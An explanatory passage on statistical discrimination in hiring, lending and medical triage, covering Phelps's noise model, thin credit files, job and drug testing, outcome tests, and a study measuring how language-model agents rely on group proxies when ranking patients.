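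The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she argues that people have a reason not to carry an earlier wrong forward, even if someone else committed it. Accuracy doesn't answer this objection, since the lender's estimate is correct only because the earlier injustice had lasting effects.

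An obvious objection to Hellman's argument is that it rules out too much. Savings, test scores and years of experience can all reflect past injustice, and a lender who ignored them all could not lend sensibly. Hellman can answer that the duty not to compound injustice is one reason among others, and that a strong enough need can outweigh it. That makes the view more plausible but less decisive, because someone still has to weigh the duty against the need. A loan that the borrower cannot repay may also compound the injustice, so the lender might do better to offer a smaller loan or a longer grace period than to ignore the risk.

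Hellman's objection does not always count against using group information. If past injustice has made a group sicker, a hospital that uses an accurate estimate of the group's higher risk will offer its members more screening. The objection applies much more clearly to a lender that uses a group's higher risk to charge its members more.

In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser draw a different conclusion from background injustice and give a qualified defense of using race in police stops. They assume that race is correlated with some crimes, and they do not defend abusive stops. They argue that much of the hurt profiling causes comes from racism in the wider society, which a stop brings to mind. Ending profiling would leave that racism in place, so profiling itself may add little enough harm that a reduction in crime could justify the practice.

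The philosopher Annabelle Lever replied that the two harms are not so easy to separate. A stop is worse for someone who already faces racism, and the police choose to impose it in those conditions. The defense also applies poorly to lending and hiring, where the harm is mainly direct. A borrower charged a higher interest rate would owe the $1,200 even in a society free of racism, and a rejected applicant would still have no job.

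### What people choose when they have nothing to gain

Economists usually assume that people discriminate statistically because they benefit from it. *Discrimination Preferences* (Gagnon and Nosenzo, 2026) tested what people do when they don't benefit. In the main experiments, 2,893 UK adults, representative by age, ethnicity and sex, decided which workers should receive a £2 bonus for a copying task the workers had already completed. In a typical decision, the participant saw six workers from each of two groups and either divided six bonuses between the groups or asked for a random draw. The groups were men and women, Black and white workers, or LGBTQ+ workers and others.

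Participants saw how much work each group had done but had no information about individual workers. This let the researchers vary the groups' average output separately from what participants earned by choosing workers from each group. In the decisions below, participants earned the same amount whichever workers they chose.

| Groups compared by | Against discrimination when average output is equal | Favor the more productive group | Against favoring it |
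|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94% | 58% | 37% |
| Ethnicity | 95% | 45% | 49% |
| LGBTQ+ status | 89% | 39% | 50% |

The last two columns come from decisions in which one group had done 50% more work on average. (The columns do not add up to 100%, largely because the researchers did not classify people who preferred one group regardless of output.) Nearly everyone refused to favor a group when the averages were equal. When the averages differed, some people favored the more productive group and others did not, although that group always included some workers who had done less than workers in the other. Most people who favored the more productive group still gave one or two bonuses to the other group.

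Some of these choices shifted when participants also earned more by picking the more productive group. Between 56% and 71% then favored that group, depending on the groups compared, and about a third gave up earnings to avoid doing so. Gagnon and Nosenzo conclude that fines or better information may not end statistical discrimination, because many people think it rewards merit.

The bonus was a reward for finished work, which probably made people think more about merit than they would in a loan decision. Few people would say that a borrower deserves a lower rate because the neighbors pay on time. The answers also depended on which groups were involved, even though the task was the same. A hiring agent trained to follow the majority in this experiment would be allowed to use an accurate average for men and women but not for LGBTQ+ applicants.

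## When one group's records say less than another's

Nearly everyone in Gagnon and Nosenzo's experiment refused to favor either of two groups with equal averages. An employer who does the same can still treat the groups differently if one group's records are noisier. Phelps described this as a second case of his model, in which both groups have the same average and spread of skill, but the test measures one group less accurately.

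Suppose groups A and B both have an average skill of 50, with s = 10. The test has n = 5 for A and n = 10 for B. The employer knows this, so it gives the score a weight of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. If one applicant from each group scores 70, the employer estimates their skill at 66 for A and 60 for B. If both score 30, the estimates are 34 and 40. Strong applicants from B lose and weak ones gain, because the employer attributes more of the difference between their scores and the average to luck.

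Records can be noisier for ordinary reasons. Fang and Moro mention language barriers between employers and minority applicants. A recent immigrant's credit file may cover a single card, and a patient who has just changed hospitals may arrive with two pages of notes instead of twenty.

### Selective and lenient decisions

The employer's estimates cluster more closely around 50 for B than for A. Their standard deviation is s × √w, which is 8.9 for A and 7.1 for B. Whether this helps or harms B depends on where the employer sets the cutoff.

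| Estimated skill required | Share of A who pass | Share of B who pass | Share of each group with that much skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.26% | 0.02% | 0.62% |
| 65 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 87% | 92% | 84% |

With a bar of 65, the employer takes almost three people from A for each one from B. Someone from A needs a score of about 69 to pass, while someone from B needs 80. An applicant with a true skill of 70 therefore has a 60% chance of passing if they belong to A and a 16% chance if they belong to B.

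With a bar of 40, group B does better than group A, and better than it would with a perfect test. An applicant with a true skill of 35, too low for the job, passes 31% of the time if they are from group A and 69% of the time if they are from group B.

So the same thin records could hurt a group applying to a top law firm and help it when applying for a store card that most people get. Triage for the last few intensive-care beds is more like hiring at the law firm, because the hospital is looking for extreme cases, and an extremely ill patient with a thin record will seem closer to average than they are.

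All of this assumes that the decision-maker adjusts for noise, and Wu and Xiao's results suggest that an AI agent might not. With a bar of 65, an agent that gave every score a weight of 0.8 would pass 9.2% of B, about twice A's rate, because B's noisier test produces more very high scores. The people it chose from B would have an average skill of about 63, compared with 69 for those from A. An employer who compared their work might conclude that B was the less able group, although the groups are equally skilled.

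### How unequal noise can lower a group's average pay

If each worker's pay equals the employer's estimate of their skill, average pay is 50 in both groups, so Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps's model described economic discrimination. Onuchic explains that unequal noise can produce a gap in average pay only if pay does not rise in a straight line with the estimate.

Aigner and Cain suggested that employers might dislike risk. With the exponential utility function that Fang and Moro use to set out the argument, a worker is worth this much to the employer:

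estimate − (c/2) × (1 − w) × s²

Here c measures how strongly the employer dislikes risk. The variance left after the test, (1 − w) × s², is 20 for A and 50 for B. If c is 0.1, the employer deducts 1 point from everyone in A and 2.5 points from everyone in B, so workers from B earn 1.5 points less on average, although they are just as skilled.

This makes more sense for a shop hiring one assistant than for a bank with 50,000 loans, where good and bad luck largely cancel out. An AI agent has no money at stake, but its operator can unintentionally give it the same aversion. An instruction such as "when in doubt, reject" works like a large c, and doubt is greatest about people with thin files.

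Average pay can also differ when the employer is not averse to risk. In work that Onuchic reviews, Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique model an employer who matches workers to tasks. Suppose a routine task yields 50 whoever does it, and a demanding task yields an amount equal to the worker's skill. The employer gives the demanding task to anyone whose estimated skill is above 50. Workers from A then produce 53.6 on average and workers from B 52.8, because the employer more often gives people from A the task at which they produce more.

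Competition for a few places makes the difference much larger. Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch (1996) modeled employers who receive more signals about members of the dominant group than about others. Their main result, according to Fang and Moro, is that the probability that the dominant group fills every place approaches one as the number of candidates per place grows. This holds whatever the distribution of the signals. In the table, the ratio of successful applicants from A to those from B likewise rises from almost 3 to 1 at a bar of 65 to about 13 to 1 at a bar of 75. Any tool that makes it easier to apply for jobs will tend to widen the difference, because employers with more applicants can set a higher bar.

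### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for unequal noise in US mortgage lending. They linked credit reports on 50 million anonymized consumers to property records and lender data, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Since nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, they checked whether each applicant, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying.

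A widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted these defaults less well for minority applicants, with an AUC 7% lower than for other applicants. For the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, the AUC was 9% lower.

Either a poor model or poor data could cause this gap. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They fitted separate models for minority applicants, and in another test gave those applicants more weight in training. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

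The credit reports themselves explained more of the gap in AUC. About half of it came from differences in default history, types of account and thickness of file. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were roughly twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made their later behavior harder to predict.

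Most of the remaining gap was among people with clean records, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a minority. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may be part of the reason. Adding payday-loan records from a specialist credit bureau to their models did not shrink the gap.

Noise of this kind is easy to mistake for bias in the score. The default rate fell less steeply with rising scores among minority applicants than among other applicants, so the same score corresponded to different default rates in different groups. Blattner and Nelson reproduced this pattern in simulations with scores that were noisy but not biased, as long as the groups also differed in their true risk.

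To estimate how much harm the noise does, they modeled a lender who combines the credit score with everything else in the application. They needed to know how risky it was to lend to applicants who were only just approved. They estimated this from the extra loans that US banks make just before regulators examine them under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in lower-income areas. If a bank makes ten extra loans before an examination and three of them default, the default rate among borrowers who were only just approved is 30%.

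Among borrowers who were only just approved, the actual default rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If banks had disliked lending to minorities, they would have turned down all but the safest minority applicants, and the minority rate would have been clearly lower. But the standard deviation of the noise in the credit score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than half of other applicants.

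Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise credit scores would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points and close about half the approval gap. Nearly half of this increase would come from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would approve. Equally precise scores would raise approvals of low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also spot more risky borrowers among them. These estimates assume normal distributions and perfect competition, and the data on marginal borrowers come from refinancing in lower-income areas, so the results may differ for other kinds of lending.

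In another simulation, Blattner and Nelson removed all the applicant information except the credit score, and the gap between groups in mistaken rejections widened. This is some reason to let an AI agent read the rest of the application, if it can weigh what it reads.

Newer statistical methods may help well-documented borrowers most. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer models. They explain that a more flexible model could affect groups differently by detecting relationships that a simpler one misses, or by inferring an excluded characteristic such as race. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest another possibility, that a file with one card and fourteen months of payments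 contains too little data for a flexible model to use well.

### Testing applicants

If thin records are the problem, the direct remedy is to collect better information about each person. But if that means adding a standardized test, it might shut out minority applicants, who often score lower on such tests.

*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied a US retail chain that introduced a personality test for job applicants at its 1,363 stores over a year. Managers had previously relied on a short paper form and an interview. In addition to these, applicants now answered 100 questions on a computer, which measured conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion. Managers saw each applicant's percentile and a color code, and the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the bottom quarter. Because stores introduced the test at different times,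 Autor and Scarborough could compare stores that had it with stores that did not yet have it. Their data covered 33,924 hires, about a quarter of whom had taken the test.

Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below, yet the racial mix of people hired did not change. The new hires stayed in their jobs 10% to 12% longer, and the increase was similar for minority and white workers.

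Autor and Scarborough explain this by comparing the test with the interviews that came before it. Managers had already been judging applicants, and the minority workers they hired without the test had tended to leave sooner. If both the interview and the test are unbiased, managers learn nothing new from the test about the groups' averages and only get better at telling applicants apart within each group. In theory this should help the group with the lower average, because the employer relies less on that average, but the effect is small in the researchers' simulations. If managers had instead learned from the test that minority applicants were worse than they had believed, they would have hired more white workers and the gap in job tenure between Black and white workers would have narrowed, but neither happened.

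The study is good evidence that a store can choose better workers without hiring fewer minority workers. It is weaker evidence on what happens when one group has thinner records, because Autor and Scarborough assume that the interview and the test are each equally precise for every group. The test improved the information about every applicant, but there may have been no gap in precision between groups for it to close. Length of stay is also only a rough measure of how well someone works.

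Drug testing had a larger effect on who got hired. Among US workplaces with at least 50 employees, the share that tested rose from 16% in 1988 to 48% in 1993. Wozniak (2014), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, compared fourteen states whose laws encouraged testing with seven whose laws restricted it and with the rest of the country. After a state encouraged testing, the share of less-educated Black men working in industries that often test rose by 7% to 10% relative to states without such a law, and by up to 30% relative to states that restricted testing. Their wages rose by 3% to 4% on the first comparison and by 12% on the second. In the restrictive states, employers seem to have hired white women in place of Black workers.

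In national surveys, 12% of Black respondents and 13% of white respondents reported using drugs in the past month. Yet many Americans believed that Black people used drugs much more than white people did. A drug test lets a Black applicant who doesn't use drugs prove it, whatever the employer assumed.

Wozniak could not tell whether testing gave employers more precise information about Black applicants or corrected a false belief about them. If employers lacked information, they would have to keep testing each new applicant. A few years of test results might be enough to correct a false belief, although an AI model that doesn't learn from those results would keep making the same error. Wozniak also had to infer the effect of testing from state laws, since no data showed which employers tested, and the evidence that the restrictive laws reduced testing is mixed.

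The drug test changed hiring and the personality test did not, plausibly because employers were badly wrong about who used drugs, while store managers already had a fair idea of how long different applicants would stay. If so, a new test would help a group most where employers underrate it or know too little about it.

### Whose file gets read

More information about an applicant is useful only if someone reads it. Onuchic describes a model of "attention discrimination" by Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2016), in which the employer sees a cue to the applicant's group, such as a name, and then decides how carefully to read the application. Reading takes effort, so the employer reads most carefully when doing so is most likely to change the decision.

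Suppose again that group A has an average skill of 50 and group B an average of 44, and that a careful reading of a file is as good as a test with n = 5. The bar is 65, and the employer rejects anyone whose file goes unread. Averaged over all the files in a group, including those that lead to rejection, reading a file gains the employer 0.17 points of skill above the bar for A and 0.03 for B. If the effort of reading a file is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the employer will read only A's files. It then hires 4.7% of A and nobody from B, although it would have hired 0.9% of B if it had read their files too.

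Bartoš and colleagues call this a cherry-picking market, because the employer is looking for a few exceptional people. In a lemon-dropping market, the employer accepts most people and reads files to catch the applicants who fall short. Suppose the bar is 30. Reading a file is now worth 0.04 points if it comes from A and 0.23 if it comes from B, so the employer reads only the files from B. It turns down 5.9% of the applicants from B and accepts everyone from A, including the few who fall short. In both markets, the employer's choice of whom to read favors the group with the higher average. Onuchic adds that in field experiments by Bartoš and colleagues, employers and landlords paid attention in ways that fit the model.

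An AI agent can read a thousand applications for very little money. If reading a file in the cherry-picking example subtracts 0.01 points instead of 0.1, reading every file is worthwhile, and the agent would pass 0.9% of group B instead of nobody. The remaining difference between the groups comes from their averages.

An operator can easily bring the problem back, though. To save money, a company might have a keyword filter or a small model discard 900 of the thousand applications before the main agent sees them. If the filter discards people because of their college or address, the agent cannot make up for it by reading the other 100 carefully. Interviews, reference calls and laboratory tests still take time and money, so an agent that decides who gets them faces the same choice as the employer who decided which files to read. Onuchic also mentions a model by Federico Echenique and Anqi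 Li (2022) in which making it easier to examine candidates can widen the gap between groups, because it changes who finds it worthwhile to acquire skill.

### Asking for more

An agent can ask applicants for information that isn't in their files. A hiring agent can ask for another work sample, and a lending agent can ask for a year of bank statements. The formula gives a reason to ask people with thin files first.

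Suppose an employer estimates two applicants at 60, the bar is 65, and both groups average 50. After their test, the remaining variance is 20 for the applicant from A and 50 for the applicant from B. One more test with n = 10 has a 0.3% chance of lifting the applicant from A over the bar and an 11% chance of lifting the applicant from B. If the agent rejected both now, it would lose far more by not testing the second applicant again.

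Asking for more information can also lead to rejections. If the bar is 40 and the employer estimates both applicants at 45, both would pass without further questions. After another test, the applicant from B has an 11% chance of falling below the bar, compared with 0.3% for the applicant from A. An agent that always asks people with thin files for more information will therefore make more accurate decisions, but it will help many of those people in selective decisions and hurt some of them in lenient ones.

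The request also takes people's time. If B's applicants must find twelve months of statements while A's applicants get an answer the same afternoon, some of B's applicants will give up. In an emergency room, a patient with a thin record may have to wait for a blood test that another patient doesn't need. A lender can reduce the burden by telling the agent to ask only when the answer could change the decision, and to judge that from the amount of evidence in the file, not the applicant's group.

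### What the new information costs

People would rather keep some of the best information about themselves private. Wozniak notes that state drug-testing laws grew partly out of concern for privacy and civil liberties, which is why some states restricted the tests that seem to have helped Black workers.

Making the test voluntary doesn't fully protect people who object to it. Suppose 12 of 100 applicants use drugs and all 12 decline the test, while 70 of the 88 who don't use drugs agree to it. Then 12 of the 30 people who decline, or 40%, use drugs. Someone who declines because they dislike giving a urine sample now looks more than three times as likely to use drugs as they did before the test existed. An agent that invites applicants to upload bank statements "if they wish" puts those who don't in a similar position.

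Bank statements can also bring group proxies into the decision. A statement may show donations to a church or mosque, payments to a clinic and money sent to relatives abroad. A language-model agent that reads the whole statement sees these details, while a scoring model that uses only monthly income and average balance does not. A lender can avoid much of this by using ordinary software to extract the totals and giving the agent only those. Applicants should also benefit from disclosing sensitive information. The payday-loan records in Blattner and Nelson's study were sensitive but did not narrow the gap in accuracy.

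### When the new signal is worse for one group

A new source of information can be noisier for the group it was supposed to help. Suppose A and B have the same average skill, and the employer starts with a test that has n = 10 for both. If the bar is 65, 1.7% of each group passes. The employer then adds a written exercise, which has n = 5 for A and n = 20 for B because many people in B are writing in a second language. The employer now knows more about everyone, but if the bar stays at 65, 5.0% of A and 2.2% of B pass.

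But if the number of jobs is fixed and the groups are equal in size, the employer has to raise the bar to about 68. Then 2.6% of A and 0.85% of B get a job. The share of B who get a job has halved, even though the employer now has better information about every applicant from B.

Bias in the exercise causes a different problem. If a test scores everyone in B 6 points too low and the employer doesn't know it, the estimate for each of them is 3 points too low when n = 10 and 4.8 points too low when n = 5. A biased test does more damage when it is more precise, because the employer trusts it more. But Autor and Scarborough argue that it matters whether the new test is more biased than whatever the employer used before. If interviewers had been underrating B by 12 points, a test that underrates B by 6 could still improve B's chances.

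Autor and Scarborough cite reviews which found that common employment tests predict job performance about equally well for minority and other workers, even though average scores differ. An employer cannot assume the same of a score that a language model gives to a cover letter or a recorded interview. To check, the employer has to compare scores with later job performance in each group, and one that has hired only four people from B cannot learn much from that comparison.

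## When the agent's beliefs about groups are wrong

Inaccurate statistical discrimination can begin when an employer misjudges a group after hiring only four of its members. It can also begin when an employer knows the average skill of everyone in a group but doesn't know that only the better-qualified members apply. People also exaggerate real differences. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states and concludes that most Floridians are old.

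False beliefs can also pass from one evaluator to the next. Onuchic describes a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which evaluators learn partly from earlier evaluators' reports, which may be biased. An AI agent that reads old performance reviews is in a similar position.

### Why unequal treatment does not reveal its cause

Suppose an auditor finds that an employer requires a test score of 60 from applicants in group A and 66 from applicants in group B. As in the earlier examples, s and n are both 10, so the employer's estimate of skill lies halfway between the score and the group average. All three employers below believe that group A averages 50 and would set these same cutoffs.

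| Employer | Believed average of B | Estimated skill required from A | Estimated skill required from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a low opinion of B | 44 | 55 | 55 |
| Dislikes B | 50 | 55 | 58 |
| Some of both | 47 | 55 | 56.5 |

An employer who thinks the groups are equally skilled but the test is noisier for B (n of about 15) would also require a 66. Researchers can't distinguish these employers by sending matched applications, no matter how many they send.

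Suppose the auditor learns that group B's true average is 50. That rules out accurate statistical discrimination, because an unprejudiced employer with correct beliefs would require a 60 from everyone. The employer may still dislike group B or have false beliefs about it. Bohren and colleagues show that researchers who assume correct beliefs will overestimate the employer's dislike when a false belief increases discrimination and underestimate it when a false belief reduces discrimination. The assumption is common. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination that appeared in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, only seven tested for false beliefs.

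Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an experiment in which 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 math questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave country, sex, age and details such as a favorite movie. An employer earned one cent for each question the hired worker had answered correctly, minus the wage, so wage gaps can be compared directly with gaps in correct answers.

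| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in correct answers | Gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans, although Americans had done about as well or slightly better. The employers believed that Indians had answered 2.72 more questions correctly, which is enough to explain the whole wage gap. Someone who looked only at wages and performance would wrongly conclude that the employers disliked Americans. They would also infer a strong dislike of men, who earned only about a third of the premium that their results justified, but the employers' beliefs explain most of that apparent dislike.

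### Finding out what the decision-maker believes

The most direct way to find out what an agent believes about groups is to ask. In the experiment, half the employers could earn a large bonus for accurate answers about the groups. Their answers were nearly identical to those of the other employers, which suggests that the others were not just justifying their wage offers. A language model's answer is harder to interpret, because the model may rank applicants without using the figure it gave. A tester would have to compare that figure with the model's choices.

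Another method is to supply more of the same kind of evidence. Suppose the employer who thinks B averages 44 and the employer who dislikes B see four test scores per applicant instead of one. The weight on an applicant's average score rises to 0.8. The first employer then requires 56.25 from A and 57.75 from B, so the gap falls from 6 points to 1.5. The second requires 56.25 and 60, a gap of 3.75. With unlimited tests, the first gap would vanish and the second would fall to 3 points.

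Bohren and colleagues prove that this method isolates dislike, but it cannot show which belief about the group affects the decision. The added evidence must also be the same type as the evidence already in the file. If a tester adds a college degree to a file that had only a test score, the gap may change because the employer thinks degrees are more informative for one group.

### The outcome test

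Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at results instead of decisions. If a lender's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally safe minority applicants. Researchers have used the test widely in lending and policing.

The outcome test can go wrong because it compares average success rates. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. The test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, even though they apply the same threshold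 to everyone. The success rate depends on how far above the threshold the searched drivers are, as well as on the threshold itself.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, suggest comparing decision rates as well as outcomes. In their example, a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time, compared with 64% in the other. The outcome test indicates that the lender is harsher on the first group. But that group also has a higher approval rate, so the combined test finds insufficient evidence of discrimination. It signals discrimination only when a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate.

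They prove that this conclusion is correct if a group's share of applicants only rises, or only falls, as the estimated chance of repayment goes up. They find that this condition roughly holds in data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. It can fail when one group's records are more informative than the other's. In their counterexample, a lender applies a single 50% threshold to everyone. It approves 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. Both tests then wrongly indicate discrimination.

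An auditor can avoid the problem with averages by comparing only people who were barely accepted, as Blattner and Nelson did with mortgages. This comparison still does not distinguish dislike from a false belief. If both groups truly average 50 and the employer requires a 66 from B, the borderline hire from B has an expected skill of 58, compared with 55 for the borderline hire from A. The 3-point difference is the same whether the employer dislikes B or wrongly thinks it averages 44. The difference is still useful to an auditor because it shows that the employer is turning away people from B who would do better than some people it hires from A.

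Many AI agents rank people without setting a cutoff. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) adapts the method to rankings by comparing people in neighboring positions. If applicants from B regularly turn out better than the applicants from A ranked one place above them, the ranking undervalues B. The test can miss a bias that is smaller than the difference in quality between neighbors. This is less of a problem on long lists, where neighbors differ less.

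### A test with a known answer

Wu and Xiao generate synthetic patients, so they don't need real outcomes. In the main version of their patient-ranking test, each patient has twelve numeric fields. Eight of them, with names such as "hemoglobin index", always affect the patient's true risk. The other four are the proxies tied to the hidden group label. The researchers set how much of the variation in risk between patients comes from the proxies, from none to about a third.

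As before, reliance is how much the model's probability of choosing a patient changes when only that patient's proxy values switch to the other group's. Each test presented 99 pairs of patients, each in both orders, so any tendency to choose the first patient would cancel out.

Wu and Xiao compare a model's reliance on proxies with two references. The first is the rule that generated the risks, which shows how much reliance full information would justify. The second is a Bayesian regression fitted to the same eighty example patients the model sees, which shows how much reliance those examples justify. The table gives reliance in percentage points for proxies with neutral, medical-sounding names.

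| Decision-maker | Proxies predict nothing | Weakly predictive | Moderately predictive | Strongly predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6 | 17 | 27 |
| Regression | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The regression's reliance on the proxies rises with the evidence, but the language models' reliance hardly changes. Wu and Xiao summarize this as a slope, which would be 1 if a model adjusted as much as the regression does. The slope was 0.05 when pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, and over two sets of field names. This means that when the regression relied on the proxies 10 points more, these models relied on them about half a point more. GPT-5.6 Terra's slope was 0.28, still far from 1, when the researchers ran it again and averaged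 two answers per prompt.

DeepSeek's results show why a changed decision isn't enough to tell whether an agent's reliance on group proxies is justified. Its reliance was 24 points when the examples justified no reliance, and 21 points when they justified 23. An auditor who only swapped the proxies and counted changed decisions would report nearly the same problem in both cases, even though almost all of the reliance was a mistake in the first case and about right in the second. DeepSeek apparently got the second case right by luck, since its reliance was much the same throughout.

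Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this either. In two six-field tests with different sets of examples, Sonnet misranked 27% and 26% of pairs, but its reliance was 10 points in one and −8 in the other.

The language models seem to have habitually used the fields, almost regardless of the evidence. The mistaken employer's errors are different because they come from one wrong number, and correcting that number would make its estimates right.

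### Reading a number as a ranking

The habit seems to come partly from how the fields are labeled. Wu and Xiao divided each uninformative proxy into four bands and labeled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The codes identified the bands just as well but had no visible order.

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
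| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

Every model relied more on ordered levels, although for DeepSeek the difference could be chance. A model that takes a higher level to mean a sicker patient will favor whichever group tends to have higher levels, even if it associates nothing with the group itself. Real files contain many ordered fields, including area deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers. A lender's agent may therefore react to a neighborhood score without holding a stereotype about the neighborhood.

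Field names also affect how much a model relies on a proxy. When the prompt had no examples, giving the uninformative proxies names related to neighborhood and occupation lowered reliance in all four models, by 7 to 21 points. The models may have treated such fields more cautiously, or they may have interpreted a high "community health index" as a sign of good health. Either way, an audit needs to use the same field names and display as the real system. In one comparison, an audit with the wrong set of names would have understated Sonnet's reliance by about 8 points.

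Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet with real hospital records, showing it two diabetes patients who were going home and asking which should get a follow-up call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and admission route, neither of which affected the risk rule. The researchers replaced these with values drawn from the pattern for the other racial group, without ever showing race. Over 1,200 pairs, this changed Sonnet's choices by an average of 0.2 points, close to the regression's 1.3.

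That result is less reassuring than it looks, because most swaps changed very little. Only 379 of the 1,200 patients got a different insurer or admission route, and the effect among them was just 0.5 points. To see whether Sonnet used the insurance field, the researchers changed one patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the US public program for people with low incomes. They also changed the risk rule so that Medicaid predicted readmission strongly enough to justify a shift of about 10 points, but Sonnet's choices shifted by 40. An audit that makes only realistic swaps can miss a strong reaction to a field that seldom changes.

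Wu and Xiao used simulated patients and one set of real records from 1999 to 2008, and they tested only Sonnet on the real records. They did not test people, so we can't tell from their study whether a nurse would misread "level 4" in the same way.

### Correcting the belief

Correcting false beliefs about groups can widen the gap in how they are treated as well as narrow it. After the employers in their study had evaluated 20 workers, Bohren and colleagues showed them each group's true average score and asked for wage offers to 10 more workers. The advantage of Indian workers halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. But women's disadvantage grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.7, because employers had underestimated how much better the men had done. The change for women is less certain statistically.

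The employers may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, and nobody measured their beliefs again. Outside the laboratory, the correct average may not be available, since performance records can reflect earlier bias. Bohren and colleagues also warn that even a reassuring statistic could backfire by drawing an employer's attention to a difference they had not been thinking about.

Of the versions of this remedy that Wu and Xiao tested on AI agents, stating the scoring rule and the weight of every field worked best. In an informal check with six fields, Sonnet's reliance on the proxies fell to exactly zero and it made almost no errors. But an operator who knows the weights can apply them with a spreadsheet, and would need the language model only to extract facts from letters and records.

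Telling the agent a group's true base rate helps much less than giving it a complete rule. Suppose a lender tells its agent that 6% of borrowers in an applicant's neighborhood default. The agent still has to work out how much of that risk the applicant's own income and credit history already account for. If low incomes explain most of the neighborhood's defaults, and the agent marks the applicant down for both income and address, it will count the same risk twice. Sonnet's success with a complete rule is not evidence that it would avoid this error.

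Labeled examples are easier to obtain than a complete rule, but they did not fix the problem. At six fields, eighty examples cut Sonnet's error rate from 37% to 21%, but its reliance on useless proxies rose from 11 points to 16. At eighteen fields, the examples barely improved its accuracy. Sonnet also relied too heavily on correlations in the examples. When the researchers adjusted the examples so that each neutrally named proxy had a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, Sonnet's reliance rose by 12 points and the regression's by 2, because the regression accounted for the other fields, which already explained most of that correlation.

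It may be better to let a fitted model set the weights. Given the same eighty examples on the main twelve-field task with useless proxies, the regression ranked 2% of pairs wrongly and Sonnet 30%. The regression's advantage depends on having enough suitable data. Its error rose to 9% with twenty examples and 19% with twelve, compared with 33% and 35% for Sonnet. The regression's error also rose, to 23%, when eighteen-field examples came from patients whose clinical fields overlapped more than those of the patients being ranked.

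A lender could still have the agent read the documents and record income, debts and missed payments, then use a scoring model fitted to its past loans to combine them. This keeps the agent's habits out of the weighting, but it doesn't help if the outcomes are biased, as with the supervisors who rated group B too low. The agent could also make mistakes when it turns the text of a letter into a number.

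Replacing ordered levels with arbitrary codes is the easiest option, and for Sonnet it eliminated the measured excess. But Wu and Xiao tried it only with fields that predicted nothing. If a higher credit tier does mean a safer borrower, hiding the order would throw away useful information. The method works better as a test of whether the agent is overreacting to how the levels are displayed than as a general fix.

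### Why competition may not correct a shared mistake

Aigner and Cain expected employers who misjudge people to lose out to competitors. The employer who believes that group B averages 38, when it really averages 44, requires a score of 72 from B to meet a bar of 55, although 66 would be enough. About 3.6% of B's applicants score between 66 and 72. Their expected skill is 55 to 58, so a better-informed rival can profit by hiring them. As rivals do this, the mistaken employer either corrects its belief or becomes less competitive.

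Competition can correct an employer's mistaken beliefs about a group only if a rival judges its applicants differently. If every employer rents the same model and follows its advice, they all reject the same people, so no employer happens to gain an advantage by hiring them, and none sees them succeed elsewhere.

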